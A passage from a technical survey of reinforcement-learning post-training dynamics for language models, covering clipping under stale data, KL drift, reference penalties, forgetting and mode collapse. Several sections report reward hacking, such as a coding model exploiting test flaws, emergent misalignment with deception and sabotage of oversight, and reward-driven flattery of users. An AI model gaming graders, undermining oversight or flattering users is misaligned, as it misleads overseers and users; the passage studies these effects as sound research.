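*Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), which narrows the clip range for the tokens with the largest mismatch. SAT finds the 90th percentile, q, of the absolute log-ratios in a batch. For each token whose absolute log-ratio, d, exceeds q, it multiplies the clip width by 1/(1 + (d/q)²) on the side towards which the ratio has moved. Suppose q is 0.1 and a rewarded token has a ratio of 1.15, so d is 0.14. Its upper bound falls from 1.20 to about 1.07, so the token stops contributing to the gradient.

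With a token-level clip at 1.2, SAT adds no restraint on rewarded tokens once q exceeds ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18, because every token above q is already outside the ordinary clipping range. Measuring staleness by the log-ratio may also strengthen the clip's bias against rare tokens. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the ratio, which Divergence PPO avoids.

Yang and colleagues tested SAT with GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The best version, which also made the trainer reuse the generator's choice of subnetworks, reached 35.8% on AIME 2024 at a lag of one step and 34.8% at a lag of eight. These are the best scores observed during training, and a best score can hide a later collapse. In the paper's example, a run at a lag of eight peaked near 34% before falling to about 14%. Evidence for a stabilising method should therefore include scores from late in the run.

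### Slower learning and useful old data

Stale data can also slow learning without causing a collapse. Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on how many versions old an answer could be. Over the first 400 steps, the model learned more slowly with higher limits, and most slowly with a limit of eight.

Training on old data can still be worthwhile because it avoids idle time. PACE, a method developed by Li, Ling and colleagues, discards surplus answers when the queue grows too long. It matched synchronous training on six mathematics benchmarks with 47.1% less processor time, and its average accuracy was 18.7% higher than unfiltered asynchronous training achieved in the same elapsed time. Li, Ling and colleagues also cite evidence from M2PO that stale answers remain useful if training suppresses extreme updates. *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025) introduced M2PO, which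 limits the spread of the importance weights.

Discarding the oldest answers could introduce its own bias, towards short answers and easy problems, because hard problems tend to need longer answers, which take longer to generate and so are older when complete. PACE reduces this effect by measuring how much the probabilities of an answer's earlier tokens have changed since the model wrote them. If they have barely changed, PACE gives little weight to how many times the model was updated while it was writing the answer.

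## How behaviour changes over whole training runs

The clip and any KL limit on an update reset with every batch, so how far a model moves over hundreds or thousands of updates depends mainly on whether those updates push it in the same direction.

### Adding up small updates

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the policy moves. If ten updates of 0.01 nats each go in the same direction, the policy moves ten times as far as it does in one update, so the total divergence is a hundred times as large, or about 1 nat. If the ten updates are at right angles to one another, the policy moves only √10 times as far, and the total divergence is about 0.1 nats.

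Reward tends to make successive updates push the policy in the same direction. If asking a clarifying question consistently earns more reward than expected, every batch pushes the policy towards asking, while the noise in the advantages differs from batch to batch and partly cancels out.

In the two-action example, asking starts at a probability of 0.2. Ten updates of exactly 0.01 nats towards asking raise it to 0.85, and the total divergence is 1.04 nats, close to the estimate. Starting from 0.5, the same ten updates raise it to 0.99, and the total is 1.64 nats. The estimate is less accurate here because it treats the policy as equally sensitive everywhere, which isn't true near certainty. Over long runs the estimate is useless. It gives 10,000 nats for a thousand aligned updates, but about twenty take an action from 1% to 99%, leaving hardly any probability to gain.

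### Slow starts

A policy can only learn directly from behaviour it samples, which slows the growth of rare behaviours. If a single parameter controls the log-odds of a behaviour, the average unclipped gradient is p(1 − p) times the reward difference, where p is the behaviour's probability. For the same reward difference, this gradient is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

With small steps of plain gradient ascent, a behaviour takes about 38 times as long to rise from 0.1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces this factor to about five if the groups are large enough to contain the rare behaviour.

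A sudden rise in a behaviour isn't evidence of a large update. If each update multiplies the behaviour's probability by 1.2, it takes 22 updates to go from 1% to above 50%. On a chart of 8,000 updates, that rise would look like a vertical line.

### What a reference penalty allows

The strength, β, of the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model determines how far the policy can drift in total. Under the policy with the best penalised score, each answer's probability is its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

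If a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and earns one more point of reward than the alternatives, the best policy produces it 13% of the time at β = 0.2 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1.

The same trade-off limits total divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can gain at most one point over the reference model, so the penalty outweighs any gain once divergence exceeds 1/β. For β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, which is enough for the policy to always give an answer that the reference model gave once in 22,000 attempts.

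*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that a reference penalty can itself favour a narrow policy. With a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the policy that maximises the penalised objective tends to concentrate its probability on a few answers. A run can therefore collapse even if it optimises that objective perfectly.

### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

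The best evidence for conservative change comes from studies of what models forget. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The GRPO runs used no reference penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared skill at the new task with scores on unrelated benchmarks.

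Models trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their earlier abilities as they learned the new task. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in earlier abilities.

The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In a toy experiment, a small network learned to tell odd from even digits, and its accuracy on pictures of clothing showed how much it had forgotten. A curve fitted to the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

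Divergence on the training prompts therefore helped predict behaviour elsewhere, at least on these benchmarks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less divergence and less forgetting with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but divergence and forgetting were less closely related. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

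Clipping doesn't seem to be the reason that reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which trains only on the model's own correct answers, both stayed close to the starting model. The two methods that used answers from other sources moved further, even though one of them also learned from wrong answers. The stated objective of 1–0 Reinforce has no ratio or clip, so the factor it shares with GRPO is training on the model's own samples. The study did not cover reinforcement learning on stale samples.

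They also prove, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under idealised conditions, that policy gradient converges to the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting one. But that policy isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose a coding model passes its tests by exploiting a flaw in them 9% of the time, passes by solving the problem 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. The closest fully rewarded policy keeps the 9-to-1 ratio between the two ways of passing, so it exploits the flaw in 90% of its answers.

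Ordinary gradient ascent can be less conservative than the theorem suggests. If each of the three outcomes has its own adjustable score, small steps raise the more common rewarded outcome faster, as Rad and colleagues calculated for reasoning modes. By the time 99% of answers earn the reward, the model solves the problem in 0.4% of its answers. The policy closest to the starting model with the same reward would still solve it in about 10%. Despite this difference, the two policies are almost equally far from the starting model, at 2.31 nats for the trained policy and 2.22 nats for the closest one.

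### Changes to few parameters

Reinforcement learning also seems to leave most of a model's weights almost unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of released models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were the same to within 0.00001, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

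A reference penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed. In a comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Mukherjee and colleagues also report little effect from gradient clipping, but they mean a limit on the gradient's norm, so the result is not evidence about PPO's ratio clip. Training on text that already had high probability under the model mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged.

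Shenfeld and colleagues trace the unchanged weights to rounding. Models often store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000001 is rounded away. When they repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

Many unchanged weights are therefore evidence that the individual changes were tiny, which fits the case for gradual change, but the model's behaviour could still have changed a lot. In the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model, about 2.2 billion weights (31.5%) changed, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that such changes spread across nearly all layers.

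### Behaviour outside the training prompts

The clip and the reference penalty compare policies only on training prompts, but a learned behaviour can spread to other prompts through shared parameters. Suppose training adds 3 to the log-odds of giving harmful advice on every prompt. This would raise the probability from 50% to 95% on one training prompt, which can take as few as four updates with a ratio of 1.2 each. It would also raise the probability from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase, on a prompt outside training.

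Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed this kind of spread in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers in one narrow area, such as health advice, legal advice, car maintenance or secure programming. They then gave the model 44 prompts that might bring out harmful answers, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

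Models rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned and less coherent as training went on, so Wang and colleagues reported results from the last checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers. Misalignment was higher in a version of o3-mini without safety training. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, which makes sense if reward can only strengthen what the model already samples.

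Their work on GPT-4o, an earlier model, suggests how a narrow reward can change so many answers. After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona" became stronger. Adding this pattern to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. If reinforcement learning strengthens such a pattern because it helps on the training prompts, the change can affect answers to any prompt that activates the pattern.

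*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which a shortcut that works on one task becomes a general habit of pursuing whatever the grader rewards. Wang and colleagues found a narrower spread in models that had learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks. These models showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

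A disposition can also change back quickly. Supervised training on insecure code made one model misaligned, and fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples then completely suppressed the misalignment.

These experiments varied the reward and the starting model, but did not isolate the effect of limiting each update. No published experiment appears to vary the clip range and then measure a disposition outside the training task. It is an open question whether a narrower clip would slow this kind of spread, prevent it, or only change how many updates it takes.

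### Losing good answers while reward rises

A policy can also get worse at parts of the training task even when every update looks small. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) raised the question of why PPO's trust region fails to prevent policies from deteriorating. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse one way this can happen, which they call coverage collapse. They measure coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce one of the best possible answers.

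In one constructed task, the starting model needs at most six attempts. REINFORCE raises the average reward at every step early in training, but it makes the best answer extremely rare before eventually finding it again. If ε is the permitted gap from the best possible reward, the number of attempts grows exponentially with 1/√ε. Cutting the gap from 0.01 to 0.0025 doubles the exponent. The result assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

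As a simpler example, suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a decent answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 49%, and the remaining 50% is spread over many thousands of answers with a reward of 0. Policy gradient changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability, so the decent answer's score rises quickly and the best answer's hardly moves. As the decent answer becomes more likely, the best answer becomes less likely. When the decent answer reaches about 99%, the average reward has risen from 0.45 to 0.89, but the best answer's probability has fallen from 1% to about 0.02%. The best answer's score now rises even more slowly, because the model almost never gives that answer.

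Clipping can't be relied on to prevent such losses. With one gradient step per batch, the clip has no effect, so PPO fails as REINFORCE does if the advantages are exact. The theorem doesn't cover several steps per batch, where the clip might change the policy's path. But even if each update kept the ratio at or above 0.8, an answer's probability could fall fifty-fold in 18 updates. The clip also can't directly protect an answer that never appears in the batch, because PPO doesn't compute a ratio for it.

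A penalty for moving away from the starting model is also weak protection against losing answers. The usual penalty measures the divergence from the trained policy to the starting model, averaged over the trained policy's own answers, so an answer that the trained policy no longer gives drops out of the average. If an answer with a probability of 1% disappears and the rest keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is only 0.01 nats.

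A stronger penalty would better protect the best answers, but it would also hold the policy close to the starting model. Huang and colleagues therefore propose moving the reference to the latest policy at regular intervals. Each stage uses a strong penalty and makes a modest improvement, and the improvements add up. If every stage solves its penalised problem accurately enough, then on most prompts the model's probability of giving a best answer never falls below half the starting model's.

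In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the clip serves a narrower purpose than the penalty. It caps how much a rewarded sample can count, so the batch size needed for a reliable update depends on the chosen bounds and not on the largest ratio that occurs. The guarantee for clipped PPO uses both a penalty and a clip, with a clip range of 0.14 to 7.4, much wider than the usual 0.8 to 1.2. By the same formula, a range of 0.8 to 1.2 would require a penalty strength of about eleven times the largest reward. Huang and colleagues also assume that each stage's optimisation succeeds when the clip is active, and leave the proof to future work.

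Moving the reference preserves good answers but removes the limit on total drift. Suppose a behaviour starts at 0.1% and earns one more point of reward than the alternatives, with β = 1. With a fixed reference, it can rise only to 0.27%. If the reference moves after each stage, the behaviour's odds grow by a factor of 2.7 every time, and after seven stages it appears in more than half of the answers. This helps if the behaviour is a rare correct solution, but an exploit that earns more reward would spread in the same way.

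### Repeated reinforcement

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that PPO can keep reinforcing the same behaviour without limit. In their example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Both start at 50%. The critic predicts 0 at first and then adopts whatever reward came last, and each advantage is added to the sampled word's logit:

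1. The model says "wedding". The advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and the word's probability rises to 73%.
2. It says "party". The advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so "party" becomes less likely and "wedding" rises to 82%.
3. It says "party" again. The critic now expects 0.5, so the advantage is zero and nothing changes.
4. It says "wedding". Because the critic expects only 0.5, the advantage is +0.5, and the probability rises to 88%.

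Each time the policy returns to "wedding" after producing "party", "wedding" gets another positive advantage, so its probability keeps approaching 100%. The same happens when the reward is 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies, even though the rewards are nearly equal.

The critic's high learning rate, which a commenter on the post blamed for the collapse, makes no difference on average. It makes the critic's prediction jump back and forth in the example, but the log-odds of "wedding" still rise by an average of p(1 − p) per sample, where p is its current probability, just as they would if the critic predicted the exact average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and finds that poor exploration or weak regularisation does not fully explain it.

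Turner and Einhorn are right that this process never reaches a stopping point, but later rewards have less and less effect. When the model outputs "wedding" 99% of the time, an accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.995, so the advantage of another "wedding" is only 0.005. Raising the probability from 90% to 99% takes about 95 samples, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% takes about 900.

The problem can be worse in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward difference. A group with rewards of 10 and 10.001 produces the same advantages as one with rewards of 10 and 11. The advantages are all zero only when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

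Turner and Einhorn's remedy is to compare each reward with a prediction for the action taken, instead of with the average over all actions. Once the prediction is accurate, the advantage is zero and the reinforcement stops. In their simple case, each action's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e raised to its reward, which gives 27% pizza and 73% cookies. This policy is also the best one under a fixed reference penalty with β = 1.

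Stopping early isn't always desirable. Another commenter gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for risking injury to a co-worker. If both actions start out equally likely, the remedy would reduce the probability of the risky one to about one in 24,000 and then stop. Further training with the ordinary advantage would keep reducing it.

The experimental support is slight. Einhorn trained a three-layer network on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. PPO immediately settled on the best strategy, while the modified method kept a mixture of strategies. However, the modified method's results varied between trials, and its policy may have been drifting towards random choice. An attempt to compare the two methods on pretrained language models failed because the models couldn't learn the game. Turner also now thinks that training on human feedback is less responsible for the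 lack of variety in language models than he had assumed.

Shard theory extends the concern about repeated reinforcement from single actions to values. It holds that values drift when reinforcement substantially changes which influences dominate everyday decisions. For example, a model might at first flatter users only where this helps win approval. If flattery keeps earning reward, it could become a stronger influence in general, and the model would then produce more flattering answers for later updates to reinforce.

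The way PPO and GRPO compute advantages limits how much rewards can reinforce a behaviour. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a single enormous reward has less effect than it would on a person. In a group of eight, no answer can have an advantage above 2.65. Reward that the critic or the group average already accounts for doesn't reinforce behaviour further, so GRPO stops strengthening flattery on a prompt once every answer flatters the user and earns the same reward. But GRPO compares answers separately for each prompt, so training can strengthen flattery again on a new kind of request where only some answers flatter and those earn more.
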